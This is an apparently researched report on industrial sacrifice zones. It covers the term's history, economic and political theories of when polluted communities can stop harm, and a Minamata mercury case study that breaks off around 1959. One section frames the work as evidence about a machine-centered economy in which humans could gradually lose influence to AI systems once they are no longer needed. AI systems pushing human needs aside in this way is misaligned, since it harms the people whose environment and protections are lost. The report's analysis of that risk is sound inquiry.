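# Sacrifice Zones: When People Harmed by Industrial Growth Could Stop It, and What That Implies for a Machine-Centered Economy

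## What a sacrifice zone is and the question the cases are asked to answer

A sacrifice zone is a populated place that industry or a state project has polluted or degraded so badly that the residents suffer severe harm while production continues. The usual examples are towns beside smelters, refineries, chemical plants, open-pit mines and weapons sites. Juskus explains in *Sacrifice Zone* that an economy producing electricity, plastic, food and weapons also produces a great deal of damage, and that sacrifice zones are where it puts that damage. Most of it goes where poor people live, or people whom the rest of the country already treats badly. The question is why some residents have managed to stop the harm while others, with what looks like the same grievance, have not.

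### Externality and abatement

Economists call a cost of production an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision to produce. Suppose a smelter earns its owners $10 million a year, while its smoke does $9 million worth of damage to the lungs, crops and houses next door. A filter that stops the smoke would cost $4 million a year. The owners make $10 million without the filter and $6 million with it, so they don't install it. But when the neighbors' losses are counted, the total gain is only $1 million without the filter and $6 million with it. This can happen without anyone at the smelter wishing the neighbors harm, because the damage doesn't appear in the owners' accounts.

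Strip mining, in which operators scrape away the surface to reach shallow coal, worked this way in the United States for decades. According to ELR's *Strip Mining Bill Reported Out by House Interior Committee* (1974), a note in a legal periodical, the method paid well partly because irresponsible operators avoided the cost of repairing the land, and they had abandoned some 2.5 million acres of it. Byrnes, Mele and Faber, reviewing a book on polluted American towns for American Scientist (2011), write that such costs tend to show up in public cleanup budgets, emergency services, medical and disability costs, and the falling value of nearby homes.

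Abatement is any measure that reduces the pollution, from a filter to a cleaner process to shutting the plant. Its cost is roughly what the owners stand to lose by giving in, so it affects how hard the residents have to push (theories of bargaining make this exact). If the smoke did only $3 million of damage, the $4 million filter would look like a waste when the owners' and neighbors' losses are added together, but without it the neighbors would still be breathing smoke they never agreed to. The idea of an externality helps identify who bears the damage, but it doesn't settle whether anyone had the right to impose it on them.

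### Where the phrase came from

The term "sacrifice zone" has at least four origin stories, which trace it to coal, cattle, American bombs and Soviet fallout. The coal origin is the best documented. In 1973 a committee of the US National Academies finished a study of whether strip-mined land in the West could recover, published as the National Academy of Sciences' *Rehabilitation potential of western coal lands* (1974). The committee's answer depended on what recovery meant. It gave no type of western land any chance of complete restoration, but gave every type a high chance of success if the country declared the mined land a "national sacrifice area", presumably because success then required almost nothing. Juskus gives the full label as "National Sacrifice Areas (Abandon the Spoils)", where the spoils are the rock and soil that miners dig out to get at the coal, and says the committee used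 it without explanation.

The words reached people who already suspected something similar. *Mining The Prairies* (Barnes, 1973) had reported from Montana that March, months before the oil embargo usually credited with starting the coal rush. Energy companies were buying up coal leases and options on water. A 1971 plan by the federal Bureau of Reclamation and 35 electric utilities outlined 42 power plants beside the mines, which would burn 210 million tons of coal a year and draw off water equal to about a third of the Yellowstone River's average flow. Montana law let the owner of mineral rights take the surface land too, and one company had already used that power to drive out ranchers around Sarpy Creek. Carolyn Alderson, the wife of a Wyoming rancher, told Barnes, "Don't lump us with the topsoil, as overburden to be tossed aside."

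So ranchers, environmentalists and Indigenous groups picked up the committee's phrase and turned it against the people who had coined it. Officials may have helped them along. The archive summary of a December 1973 broadcast, MPR's *Russell Means talks about his election campaign on the Pine Ridge Reservation* (1973), attributes to the Interior Department's chief lawyer the view that the Northern Cheyenne, and Indian people generally, would have to sacrifice their land and resources for the good of the rest of America. (Means was a leader of the American Indian Movement and no friend of the department, so the wording may owe something to him.)

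By the early 1970s, Juskus writes, ranchers and public land managers in states such as Colorado and Wyoming commonly fenced off a "sacrifice area" around feeding pens, where the animals could trample the ground to mud and spare the rest of the pasture. Juskus argues that the phrase passed from ranching into energy planning. The committee probably borrowed the local term, though this remains an inference because the committee never explained its choice of words.

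The claim that the term "sacrifice zone" came from the American nuclear program appears mostly in connection with Steve Lerner's *Sacrifice Zones*, a 2010 book about twelve polluted communities. The description of the book in *Sacrifice Zones Info* (2011) credits US officials with coining the term for land that bomb-making had contaminated with radioactive material, and the reviewers in American Scientist repeat the claim. Officials did use the term later. Davis, in *Dead West*, cites a 1992 book in attributing "national sacrifice zones" to Michael Carricato, once the Pentagon's top environmental official. IEER (2012), a research institute critical of the nuclear industry, describes talk within the nuclear establishment of giving badly contaminated sites that name. Its article gives costs in 1996 dollars, so it probably dates from the late 1990s. These uses came some twenty years after the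 coal study.

There is even less evidence that the term began in the Soviet Union. Pierotti's *Uses of the term "National Sacrifice Area"*, a set of teaching notes, quotes a Washington Post review of Lerner's book as saying that the term arose there, for populated areas ruined by fallout. The quotation includes no Russian phrase, document or date, and it contradicts the description of the book under review. *From rationalized exploitation to supra sacrifice zones* (Ipsen and McMillan Lequieu, 2024), a history of the phrase in scholarship, the press and activism, also traces its first use to an American report from the energy crisis. That seems right unless someone finds an earlier document.

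The term first referred to sacrificing land, but over the following decades it came to refer to sacrificing people. *Fighting Words on the Humanity of Marxism* (Fraser and Hoddersen, 1981) reported that by July 1980 Means was denouncing "national sacrifice areas" for uranium mining on Indian land. When the periodical Fifth Estate printed the talk, Means's *On The Future of the Earth*, its introduction said that the government and the energy companies had already designated the Black Hills as such an area. Lerner completed the shift from land to people. In a passage from his book that Little quotes in *Sacrifice Zones*, he justifies the term by pointing to poor and minority residents who must make sacrifices of health and money "that more affluent people can avoid".

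The phrase reached the United Nations in 2022. Boyd (2022), in *The right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment*, a report he wrote as the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and the environment, defines a sacrifice zone as a place where residents suffer devastating harm to body and mind, and violations of their human rights, because they live in a pollution hotspot or on heavily contaminated ground. He describes some twenty places region by region and leaves others to an annex. In Kabwe, Zambia, where companies mined and smelted lead, 95 percent of children have raised levels of it in their blood. In Norilsk, in the Russian Arctic, Indigenous people near the nickel works live ten years less than the national average. More than 40 large petrochemical and related plants stand close to the Aamjiwnaang First Nation in Sarnia, Ontario. (On origins, Boyd stretches the nuclear story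 to cover British, French and Soviet tests as well, and the only work he cites there is Lerner's.)

Boyd defines a sacrifice zone by what its residents suffer, so his definition covers harms with very different causes. Chernobyl is on his list, as is Abidjan, where illegal dumping of a ship's toxic waste in 2006 killed 15 people. He even extends the idea to places that drought or rising seas are making uninhabitable, where there may be no polluter nearby. These are terrible cases, but it is hard to ask why residents couldn't stop the harm when it came from a sudden accident like the explosion at Chernobyl.

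### What those in charge knew

Discussions of sacrifice zones often do not distinguish between harm that nobody foresaw, harm that owners or officials knew about and tolerated, and harm that somebody planned. The harm in one place can change from one kind to another. In Tallevast, a small Black community in Florida, the chemical spills at a weapons plant may well have begun as accidents. But the plant's owner, Lockheed Martin, had long known about them. It told county officials but decided not to tell the residents, who drank from wells. According to a review in American Scientist, the residents found out only after three years of not being told, when a woman asked a drilling crew why they were boring a hole in her lawn.

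The harm in Tallevast was tolerated harm at least from the day the company knew about it. The same review includes other examples. In Corpus Christi, Texas, state monitors found benzene, which causes cancer, at seven times the acceptable level, but state regulators maintained that there was no health concern. In Greenpoint, Brooklyn, New York officials made a private deal that let the oil companies responsible for a vast underground leak remove the oil gradually, with no deadline and no fines.

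In other cases, the harm is planned. Boyd writes that the Soviet Union set off 456 nuclear explosions in the Semipalatinsk region of Kazakhstan without informing the people who lived there. The planners presumably did not want to give anyone cancer, but they wanted the tests, and they chose a place where other people would bear the consequences.

The distinction changes what residents need. If nobody knew about the harm, finding out may be enough, since a decent or merely nervous owner might fix it. If the regulator already has the monitor readings, more readings will probably not move anyone, and residents need some other way to force a change. If the harm is planned, the best chance to stop it probably comes before construction starts.

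Whether a harm was "known" depends on the standard of proof. Byrnes, Mele and Faber found that in case after case, officials insisted on absolute proof of serious health effects before they would act. By that standard, hardly any harm would count as known in time to stop it. A fairer standard is whether the people in charge had evidence of severe harm and its likely source that was strong enough that they would have acted if their own families had lived there.

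### A verdict or a measurement

To call a place a sacrifice zone is to accuse someone. Juskus, who likes the term, concedes that people have mostly used it to "name and judge" rather than to quantify, despite some attempts to put numbers on it, such as ProPublica's 2021 map of cancer-causing industrial air pollution. There is no agreed level of pollution at which a town becomes a sacrifice zone. Thomas, Joseph and Crow‐Miller (2026), in *Respatializing Toxic Harm*, object to the word "zone". They argue that pollutants seep, leak and drift, so the word wrongly suggests that the harm is contained and that people outside the zone are safe. They would rather track the injury in people's bodies than draw a line on a map.

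Both objections seem fair, and there is a further problem with learning from the cases. Places usually get the name because somebody there protested loudly enough for a journalist or a UN rapporteur to hear. Towns that suffered quietly are missing, and so are towns that won early and never became notorious. Famous sacrifice zones are therefore a skewed sample of disputes between polluters and their neighbors, and I don't think any definition can fully fix that.

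To keep the comparison fair, this report counts a place as a sacrifice zone if the harm to residents was severe, those in charge knew of it, and they kept up output anyway. Applying this test doesn't require drawing an exact boundary or explaining anyone's motives. The Chernobyl disaster doesn't qualify because the harm came from an explosion rather than from continuing production. Corpus Christi appears to qualify, provided the illness there is as bad as residents say. Montana in 1973 doesn't qualify because the 42 power plants were still only planned. But a rancher who keeps such a plant from opening has done better than one who fights it for thirty years, so the comparison also includes proposed projects.

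### Four things that "stopping it" can mean

Prevention keeps the harm from starting. The Northern Cheyenne were attempting it in early 1973. Barnes reported that they had put off negotiations over four coal gasification plants Continental Oil wanted to build on their reservation and had decided to draft their own environmental code. Federal and state environmental laws didn't cover reservations at the time.

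Abatement cuts a plant's pollution but leaves the plant running. Most local leaders in Lerner's twelve communities wanted this. In the passage Little quotes, they "rarely" wanted to shut the industry down; they wanted officials to enforce the existing rules and owners to install the best available controls. Even abatement can be slow. In Corpus Christi, Suzie Canales worked for years before she began to have some success contesting refineries' air permits. She ran her own health surveys and filmed the smoke from a refinery, and the FBI questioned her about the filming.

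Closure is the extreme case of abatement, but it should be counted separately because it also ends the output, jobs and tax revenue. Closure doesn't always end the harm. The Pata Rât landfill in Cluj-Napoca, Romania, closed in 2015, but Boyd reports that thousands of Roma still live in the area, exposed to arsenic, lead and dioxins.

Under compensation or removal, the polluter or the state pays residents for the damage or buys their homes so that they leave. In Pensacola, Florida, the federal Environmental Protection Agency dug up more than 300,000 tons of contaminated soil and piled it 60 feet high in a Black neighborhood, under a plastic cover that was still there ten years after its intended lifespan. The residents demanded relocation and eventually won it, though most got very little for their homes or moved into worse ones. White homeowners in a polluted Pennsylvania community did much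 better, according to American Scientist. A buyout ends the residents' exposure but leaves the pollution in place. It can also save the polluter money. If the neighbors of the invented smelter would leave for $2 million a year, the owners would save $2 million by paying them instead of running the filter. Getting away from the smoke may be a real gain for a family, but this outcome is closer to a no than a yes on the question of whether people could stop what was happening to their home.

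### Why the cases matter for AI

In a machine-centered economy, AI and robots would do most of the work, and much of the output would go to running them and building more. Humans need breathable air, clean water and a fairly narrow range of temperatures, and there might be little economic reason to preserve these conditions. People who fear such an economy, including those who think humanity could lose its influence gradually and without a machine revolt, ask what would protect humans whose surroundings are in the way of growth. Residents of sacrifice zones have already faced a version of this problem, though the owners and officials they dealt with were human. Some residents were useful to the polluter as workers, or to the government as voters and taxpayers. Some could turn to a court or a foreign government, and some had little protection of any kind. How they fared is limited evidence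 about which of these protections worked and which might still work if nobody needed human labor.

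## Theories of when harmed people can stop a polluter

Several theories in economics and political science help explain why some polluted towns win and others lose, though they were mostly developed to study other subjects, such as stray cattle, labor unions and the kings of early modern Europe. The theories differ on why residents are weak. Residents may lack a legal right, the organization to use one, or anything that the polluter or the government needs.

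### Bargaining over the smoke

The economist Ronald Coase started from the observation that stopping a harm also imposes a loss on someone. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) describes a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a neighbor's fields, where a third steer would destroy $3 worth of crops. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, the third steer costs him an extra $3. If it doesn't, the farmer would offer him up to $3 to get rid of the steer, and he would have to turn that money down to keep it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it brings in enough to cover the $3, so the law determines who pays whom but doesn't change the size of the herd.

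According to the Coase theorem, if bargaining costs nothing, a polluter and its neighbors will settle on the same amount of pollution whoever holds the legal right. Rights would then hardly affect whether a sacrifice zone gets cleaned up, but the theorem requires more than free bargaining. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema 2020), a history of the idea, gives a version that holds up logically. One condition of that version is that people's wealth must not limit what they can bid for things they value for personal reasons, of which health is presumably the most important.

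A hypothetical plant, with different figures from the smelter's, earns $10 million a year while it pollutes. Abatement would cost it $3 million a year. The 2,000 households nearby would together want at least $8 million a year to put up with the smoke, but they could pay at most $1 million, or $500 each, to prevent it.

If the residents have a right to clean air, the plant would have to pay them $8 million for their consent to keep polluting, which would leave it with $2 million. Abatement would leave it with $7 million, so it cleans up. If the plant has a right to pollute, it will clean up only if somebody pays it at least $3 million. The residents have only $1 million, so it pollutes. The outcomes differ, even though pollution would harm the residents equally in both cases, because their wealth limits how much they can offer the plant but doesn't limit the payments they can refuse.

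The result depends on the cost of abatement, and changing that one number shows where the right matters:

| Yearly cost of abatement | Residents hold the right | Plant holds the right |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | Plant cleans up at its own expense | Residents pay the plant to clean up |
| $3 million | Plant cleans up at its own expense | Plant pollutes |
| $9 million | Plant pays residents at least $8 million and pollutes | Plant pollutes |

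So when abatement costs between $1 million and $8 million, who holds the right determines whether there is smoke. If abatement costs less, even poor residents can pay for it, and if it costs more, the plant would rather pay them to accept the smoke. Asking which outcome is efficient doesn't settle the matter, because choosing how to measure the harm comes close to choosing who has the right. If we measure the harm by what residents would pay to avoid it, it is $1 million, and a $3 million filter costs more than the harm it prevents. If we measure it by what they would accept to bear it, the harm is $8 million, and the filter is well worth its cost.

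An orchard owner who couldn't afford a filter might borrow the money, because the fruit that the filter saved would repay the loan. Medema points out that a shortage of cash is no obstacle in theory when both sides are bargaining over wealth. But residents who prevent a child's asthma gain no income from it to repay a lender. People may also demand more to give up clean air than they would pay to get it, because they have no good substitute for it or because they value things more once they have them. Coase later replied that differences in income "will normally be so insignificant that they can be safely neglected". That is plausible for a farmer losing a few tons of crops, but much less so for a poor town with lead in its air.

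Transaction costs make things worse. Coase lists the costs of finding the other party, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that people keep to it. If the 2,000 households were richer and could raise $4 million, that ought to be enough. But if they had to spend $1.5 million of it on lawyers, meetings and air monitors, they would have only $2.5 million left to offer, and the plant would still pollute. When the residents hold the right, these costs fall mostly on the plant, which would need 2,000 signatures to keep its smoke. So transaction costs tend to protect whoever starts with the right. Private information has a similar effect. The plant knows what abatement would cost and can claim it is $6 million. Medema reports a proof by Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page that when two parties bargain with such private information, even the best outcome they can reach favors the holder of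 the right.

Whether residents can stop a polluter also depends on the kind of right they have. An injunction forces the plant to clean up or pay the price the residents ask, while damages let it keep polluting at a price the court sets. If the court counts only crops and doctors' bills and sets damages at $2 million, the plant will pay and keep polluting. Courts have sometimes refused injunctions because a plant was worth more than the farms around it.

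Coase called the assumption that bargaining is free very unrealistic, and thought direct government regulation was one possible answer to smoke that affects a vast number of people. The bigger objection to using his analysis to explain who wins is that it takes the distribution of rights as given. Residents often have to organize to get their rights from legislatures and courts, and then to get officials to enforce them.

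### Why a whole town may do less than one company

The economist Mancur Olson argued that people who share an interest often fail to act on it, even when they all know what they want. His dictionary entry *collective action* (Olson 2008) gives pollution abatement as an example of a public good, which reaches everybody in a group whether or not they helped to get it. Each of the 2,000 households bears $4,000 of the $8 million harm. Suppose that joining the campaign raises the chance of winning by one in a thousand. Joining is then worth $4 a year to a household, too little to make up for the evenings lost to meetings, so the household does better to stay home and hope that the neighbors go. The neighbors have the same reason to stay home. Meanwhile, the company would bear the whole $3 million cost of abatement, so it has a strong reason to hire a lobbyist.

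In Olson's account, groups can escape this trap if they are small enough for each member's effort to matter, or if they have selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributed. For example, a union can make membership a condition of employment, but the unemployed have no workplace in which to do this. Established and well-placed groups usually have more of these incentives, so Olson expected collective action to favor them on the whole. His 1965 book, *The Logic of Collective Action*, has a section on "forgotten groups" who suffer in silence.

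The theory predicts that residents who already belong to an organization, such as a union or a fishing cooperative, will fight earlier and harder than scattered residents who have never met. It also predicts that, other things equal, a large group will do worse than a small one, but some evidence points the other way. Oliver (2014), in *Paradox of Group Size*, observes that Black Americans and women have built much larger movements than Armenian Americans or paraplegics have, and that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors. A lawsuit against a smelter costs about the same whether 2,000 people breathe the smoke or 200,000 do, and a city of 200,000 is more likely to contain a willing lawyer, a rich donor and a few very determined residents, who may be enough to bring one.

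Suzie Canales spent years contesting refinery permits in Corpus Christi, and she clearly didn't do it for $4. Ostrom notes in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Stated that strongly, it is false, but the milder claim that large groups contribute less than their shared interest would justify is harder to dismiss.

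### Leaving and complaining

A household that doesn't join the campaign can still move away. Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice", and asked how each affects a firm, organization or state whose performance is getting worse. Customers who leave take their money with them, so a complaint is more effective when backed by a believable threat to leave. But exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. In a polluted town, those who leave early may be the people best able to complain to the regulator, such as doctors and teachers. The families who remain can't easily follow them because nobody wants to buy their houses.

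The threat of exit seems to have helped clean Pittsburgh's air. The city council passed a smoke ordinance shortly before the United States entered the Second World War, but the war delayed it. According to the Walker Foundation's *Cleaning Up the Air*, the smoke then got so bad that U.S. Steel, Alcoa, Westinghouse and other companies had trouble recruiting office workers and threatened to move their headquarters out of town. David Lawrence then won the mayor's office on a platform that included cleaner air. The office workers who refused to move to Pittsburgh may have done as much to clean its air as its longtime residents did. Gonzalez (2005), in *The Politics of Air Pollution*, goes further and argues that local economic elites drive clean-air policy in general. If so, residents tend to get clean air when local business wants it too.

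Hirschman's theory is harder to apply to sacrifice zones because a smelter's neighbors are usually not its customers. Exit gives people leverage only when their absence would hurt the company. If all 2,000 households left, the invented plant might not lose any money, and the complaints would stop. Exit also doesn't always weaken voice. Hirschman later wrote that in East Germany in 1989, the mass departure of citizens helped set off protests by those who stayed.

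Companies can also threaten to leave, and their threat is often stronger than the residents'. The Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* reports a 1969 account by Carl Weigand, an acting air pollution chief in industrial northwest Indiana. He said that a company sometimes only had to call a councilman or city hall and mention that "we could move this operation", and pollution policies would go unenforced.

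### Grievances that never become disputes

Sometimes a company can delay pollution controls without even intervening. In a 1971 study, the political scientist Matthew Crenson asked why some American cities had failed to make dirty air a public issue. Lukes (2021) recounts the study in *Power*, first published in 1974. Crenson compared Gary and East Chicago, neighboring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally bad air. East Chicago acted to control its air pollution in 1949, while Gary waited until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organization at the time. Gary had a strong party organization and was a one-company town dominated by U.S. Steel, one of the firms that threatened to leave Pittsburgh over the smoke.

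U.S. Steel had built Gary, and people there credited the company with the city's prosperity. Crenson found that they held back from challenging its pollution because of what they expected the company to do, even though it seldom intervened. Executives told campaigners that they agreed air pollution was terrible, but did nothing to help or hinder the campaign. "If only there had been a fight," one campaigner recalled, "then something might have been accomplished!" The issue eventually surfaced, largely because the state or federal government was threatening to act. Even then, by Crenson's account, the company's reputation shaped the content of the city's air pollution ordinance.

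Crenson couldn't tell from two cities which difference mattered, so he also used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Dirty air tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power, and it was probably less likely to become one where industry stayed silent about it. Strong party organizations also held the issue back, because clean air gave them few favors to hand out. Where industry seemed powerful, though, a strong party made the issue more likely to come up. Crenson thought this was because the party would use the issue to gain influence with industry. His reasoning partly overlaps with Olson's, since the costs of clean air would be concentrated on industry while the benefits would be spread thinly across the city.

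Critics objected that nobody can study what doesn't happen. Lukes quotes the political scientist Nelson Polsby, who argued that infinitely many things fail to happen in any town and that outsiders should not choose which of them the residents should have wanted. Raymond Wolfinger added that when people don't behave as a theory of their interests predicts, either someone exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and the researcher can't tell which. Lukes replies that most people would rather not be poisoned, and that East Chicago shows what similar people did where no single company dominated. That is a fair answer, but Lukes applies it only if clean air would not have meant unemployment.

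In Gary the condition was shaky. Time later reported that U.S. Steel had shut a mill there because it said it could not yet curb the fumes. The closure could have put 2,500 people out of work in a city where unemployment was already near 15 percent. People who suspected this might happen had a sensible reason to keep quiet, whatever they thought of the smoke. East Chicago had several steel companies, so it risked less by annoying one of them. Crenson's evidence therefore fits an explanation based on dependence on one employer at least as well as a subtler one based on power over what people think to demand. According to a summary of Hurley's history of Gary, manufacturers and affluent white suburbanites also exploited race and class divisions after the war to protect their own interests.

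John Gaventa found a more extreme case in the Clear Fork Valley, on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. The London-based American Association owned about 85 percent of the land there, some 50,000 acres, and more than 2.2 million tons of coal left its property each year, according to Facing South's *In Appalachia*. In *Power and Powerlessness*, Gaventa (1982) asked why people there appeared so quiet despite the inequality. He traced this to the history of the company's control of land and minerals. Over time, that power kept some issues and voices out of politics, and at the extreme it could lead people to accept and even defend the arrangement. After a defeat, the next generation may therefore not try to challenge the company.

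The anthropologist James Scott objected that Gaventa might have missed resistance that people were hiding from researchers as well as from the powerful. Gaventa (2018), in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, calls this one of the most useful critiques of the book and describes two large community groups that have since formed in the area. Both grew out of activists' research into who owned the land, and both started with a few people in places that mining companies dominated. Quiet residents may therefore be waiting for an opening, but a dominant industry's decline doesn't necessarily provide one. Gaventa and Schwartzman (2026), in *Power and Just Transitions*, returned to the valley after coal's decline and found new forms of power alongside old ones. *Transition to What?*, an article on West Virginia, reports that militant protest against coal's harms shrank as mining did,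 though perhaps there was just less mining to protest against.

Some regulators treat a lack of complaints as evidence of what people want. The US Environmental Protection Agency relied on local complaints to deal with industrial odors instead of regulating them uniformly. Levine (1994), in *Between Choice and Sacrifice*, points out that this policy assumes local conditions reflect a conscious choice by a community of like-minded people. Crenson and Gaventa would expect complaints to be rarest in some of the places where residents are least free to complain.

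### Being needed

The sociologist Charles Tilly offered a harsher account of why powerful people protect anyone. His *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) compared the rulers of early modern Europe to racketeers, who charge people for protection against dangers they partly create. Rulers needed money to defeat their rivals in war, so they had to tax and borrow from the people under their control, which gave them a lasting interest in those people's wealth. When people resisted, rulers had to concede some protection and accept some limits on what they could do.

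Tilly borrows arithmetic from the historian Frederic Lane. A prince collects 75 in taxes, spends 50 on holding off enemies and keeping his subjects in line, and has 25 left. Suppose resistance raises his costs to 65, leaving him only 10. A concession that costs him 5 and restores calm would leave him with 20, so he makes it. If the 75 came from a silver mine that foreigners worked, his subjects could still riot, but they could no longer threaten his income.

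The general claim is that states and firms look after people they need. It predicts that residents will do better where the polluter can't easily replace them as workers, or where the government relies on their taxes, votes or military service. It also predicts that they will lose protection when they are no longer needed, and many fears about a machine-centered economy rest on this prediction.

Tilly acknowledged that the essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name" and warned against simply reading other countries' futures from Europe's past. The claim itself also has a problem, because a government may need the polluter as well as the residents. Tilly writes that European rulers developed a lasting interest in helping capital to accumulate, because they could tax it and borrow from its owners. A modern government that depends on a smelter's taxes and exports has a similar reason to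 side with the smelter's owners. To judge whether the residents' usefulness will protect them, one has to compare what the government would lose by offending them with what it would lose by offending the owners.

People can also be needed as a group but have little bargaining power individually. European kings gave tax exemptions and honorary offices to powerful local lords, who could have raised armies against them. A laborer whom an employer can replace within a week has no comparable power. A firm that needs people's labor also may not need them to be healthy at sixty. U.S. Steel needed thousands of workers in Gary, but the city acted on air pollution thirteen years later than East Chicago did.

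Residents may still find help elsewhere even if nobody nearby needs them. Tilly cites the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's view that an authority's standing depends less on the people it rules than on whether other powerful people back its decisions. If that is right, a mayor who can safely ignore 2,000 households may have to listen when a national government or a court takes up their complaint. State and federal pressure in Gary fits this view, but one example is weak support.

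### Five conditions to test

According to these theories, five conditions should help residents stop a harm: cheap abatement, enforceable rights, indispensability, outside allies and accepted proof of harm. Each could raise the odds of success without being necessary or sufficient. A single contrary case would refute the claim that a condition always works, but only a pattern across many cases could show that the condition makes no difference.

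If cheap abatement matters, owners should give in sooner when a remedy would take only a small part of their profits. It would count against this theory if owners often held out for years against remedies they knew were cheap but gave in quickly over expensive ones. The relevant cost is what people could reasonably have estimated at the time, because owners have reasons to exaggerate the cost during a dispute, and a remedy that worked can look cheap afterward.

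Enforceable rights should matter most where residents are too poor to pay the polluter to stop. This claim would be doubtful if residents with such rights went on breathing the smoke about as often as similar residents without them. Deciding that a right was unenforceable because the residents lost would make the claim impossible to disprove. A fair test judges enforceability by whether courts had already ruled against comparable polluters and whether the state had carried out those rulings.

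The indispensability theory would look weaker if polluters had poisoned workers they couldn't replace for as long as they poisoned people they had no use for. It would also look weaker if people with no economic or military value to anyone powerful had repeatedly won, unless an outside ally explained their victories. Any test has to measure how much the workers depend on the polluter as well as how much the polluter depends on them, since a town full of essential workers may have no other employer.

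The effect of outside allies is harder to judge, because allies may choose fights that residents were already winning. If a court or a national newspaper usually got involved after the owners had decided to clean up, its help would explain little. The case for this condition would also be weaker if residents with strong allies did no better than similar residents without them.

Proof of harm counts as accepted once the people with the power to stop the pollution no longer seriously dispute that it caused the harm. Proof can fail as an explanation if pollution continues for years after those people accept the evidence, which would show that proof isn't enough, or if residents win while the science is still unsettled, which would show that they didn't need it. If both were common, the health surveys and air samples that campaigners spend so much time on would matter less than they hope.

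## Minamata: how mercury discharge went on for twelve years after the disease was found

In Minamata, a city in southern Japan, researchers took only six months to link a new and often fatal disease to fish from the bay and to suspect the chemical plant that drained into it. The plant kept discharging mercury for another eleven and a half years, so the case is a good test of whether proof of harm is enough to stop the harm.

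The plant belonged to Chisso, Japan's most advanced chemical company in the 1950s. The European Environment Agency's *Minamata disease*, a history by Takashi Yorifuji, Toshihide Tsuda and Masazumi Harada, traces what the company and the government knew each year. Harada had worked on the disease since 1961 and traveled to a UN conference with patients, so the history's guesses about motives tend to favor the patients. But Japan's Supreme Court had already reached a similar view of the state's behavior in 2004.

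### From the catalyst to the fish

From 1932 the plant made acetaldehyde, a chemical used to make acetic acid and plastics, by combining acetylene gas with water. The reaction needed mercury as a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without becoming part of the product. Some of the mercury combined with carbon to form methylmercury. According to the National Institute for Minamata Disease's *Minamata disease and mercury*, this by-product traveled with the acetaldehyde into the evaporator and stills and left in the water drained from them.

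Fish and shellfish took in methylmercury through their gills and their food, and fish that ate other fish accumulated more. Local fishing families ate their catch every day. Methylmercury damages particular parts of the brain and nerves. Patients lost feeling in their hands and feet, could see only what was straight ahead, and had trouble hearing, speaking and walking.

The plant made 9,159 tonnes of acetaldehyde in 1940 and didn't match that figure after the war until 1955, the year before doctors reported the disease. By 1960, the year after a company doctor reproduced the disease in a cat, output had grown about fivefold, to about 45,200 tonnes. The waste also became more dangerous. In 1951 Chisso replaced manganese with iron in the process to raise output, and by one later estimate, methylmercury waste grew more than eightfold between then and 1959.

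Much of the acetaldehyde went into octanol, which was used to make plastics and which Japan had previously imported. By 1959 the Minamata plant made 85 percent of the country's octanol. Japan had run a trade deficit since the war, so officials in Tokyo also wanted the plant to keep running.

### Warnings before 1956

Fishermen had complained about the plant for thirty years before anyone reported a disease. In 1926 their cooperative accepted 1,500 yen from Chisso on condition that it never complain again. They complained again, and in 1952 the government of Kumamoto Prefecture, the region that includes Minamata, sent an official named Reiji Miyoshi to inspect the plant. Chisso had already told the prefecture in a document that it used mercury. Miyoshi recommended analyzing the waste water, but the prefecture didn't, and none of the scientists who later spent years looking for the poison used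 the document.

The fishing catch fell from an average of about 459 tonnes a year in 1950–1953 to 96 tonnes in 1956. In August 1954 the local daily reported that the hundred or so cats in the fishing village of Modo had gone mad and died, and that mice were overrunning it. Takeshi Takamine, a former editor-in-chief of the newspaper, points out in *A Social History of Minamata Disease* that most of the clues were in that short article. Cats brought in from elsewhere had died too, so the cause was in the village. Modo had no rice paddies, which ruled out pesticides, and its cats ate fish.

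A Chisso researcher had shown in 1951 that making acetaldehyde produced organic mercury (mercury bound to carbon). It isn't clear whether the company understood then that this was poisonous. The prefecture could have tested the water, as its own official had recommended, though it would be unfair to expect anyone in 1954 to work out every step linking the cats' deaths to the factory's catalyst.

### Proof without a ban

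On 21 April 1956 a doctor at Chisso's hospital examined a five-year-old girl who walked and talked as if she were drunk. Her little sister fell ill two days later. The hospital notified the public health center on 1 May, the official date of the disease's discovery. By the end of the year doctors had identified 52 patients, 17 of whom had died.

Doctors at first suspected an infection and moved patients to an isolation ward. Health officials sprayed the families' homes with disinfectant, and neighbors shunned them for years. But medical researchers at Kumamoto University mapped the cases and found that the disease was associated with fishing and with how much fish from the bay people ate. On 3 November they reported that it was food poisoning from fish containing a heavy metal, which probably came from the plant's waste water.

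The quickest way to protect people at that point was to keep them from eating the fish. Japan's Food Sanitation Act let a prefecture ban the sale of a food that was making people ill. Shizuoka Prefecture had used it for poisonous shellfish in 1950, without knowing what the poison was. Kumamoto had the same power but asked the health ministry for an opinion first. In September 1957 the ministry replied that the Act didn't apply, because there was no clear evidence that all the fish in the bay were poisonous. Takamine observes that proving this would have meant catching every fish in the bay and feeding each one to a cat.

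Although a ban on fish would not have stopped the discharge, it would have exposed Chisso to compensation claims, which may be why the prefecture didn't act alone. A lawyer later asked the ministry official who had advised against the ban why he had gone beyond the law to import polio vaccine from Russia but wouldn't apply an existing law in Minamata. He replied that there had been no Chisso behind the polio outbreak. Doubts about the fish seem to have had little to do with his advice. Many residents never heard about the findings, and poor fishing families had no other way to live.

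In July 1958 the health ministry told other ministries and the prefectures that the plant's discharge had poisoned the fish. Chisso responded in September by moving the acetaldehyde drain from the bay to the Minamata River, partly to dilute the waste. Hajime Hosokawa, the director of the company's hospital, objected, warning that if people near the river fell ill, that would prove the waste was the cause. The company went ahead without telling the residents, and from 1959 people fell ill in other villages around the Shiranui Sea, the larger body of water beyond the bay.

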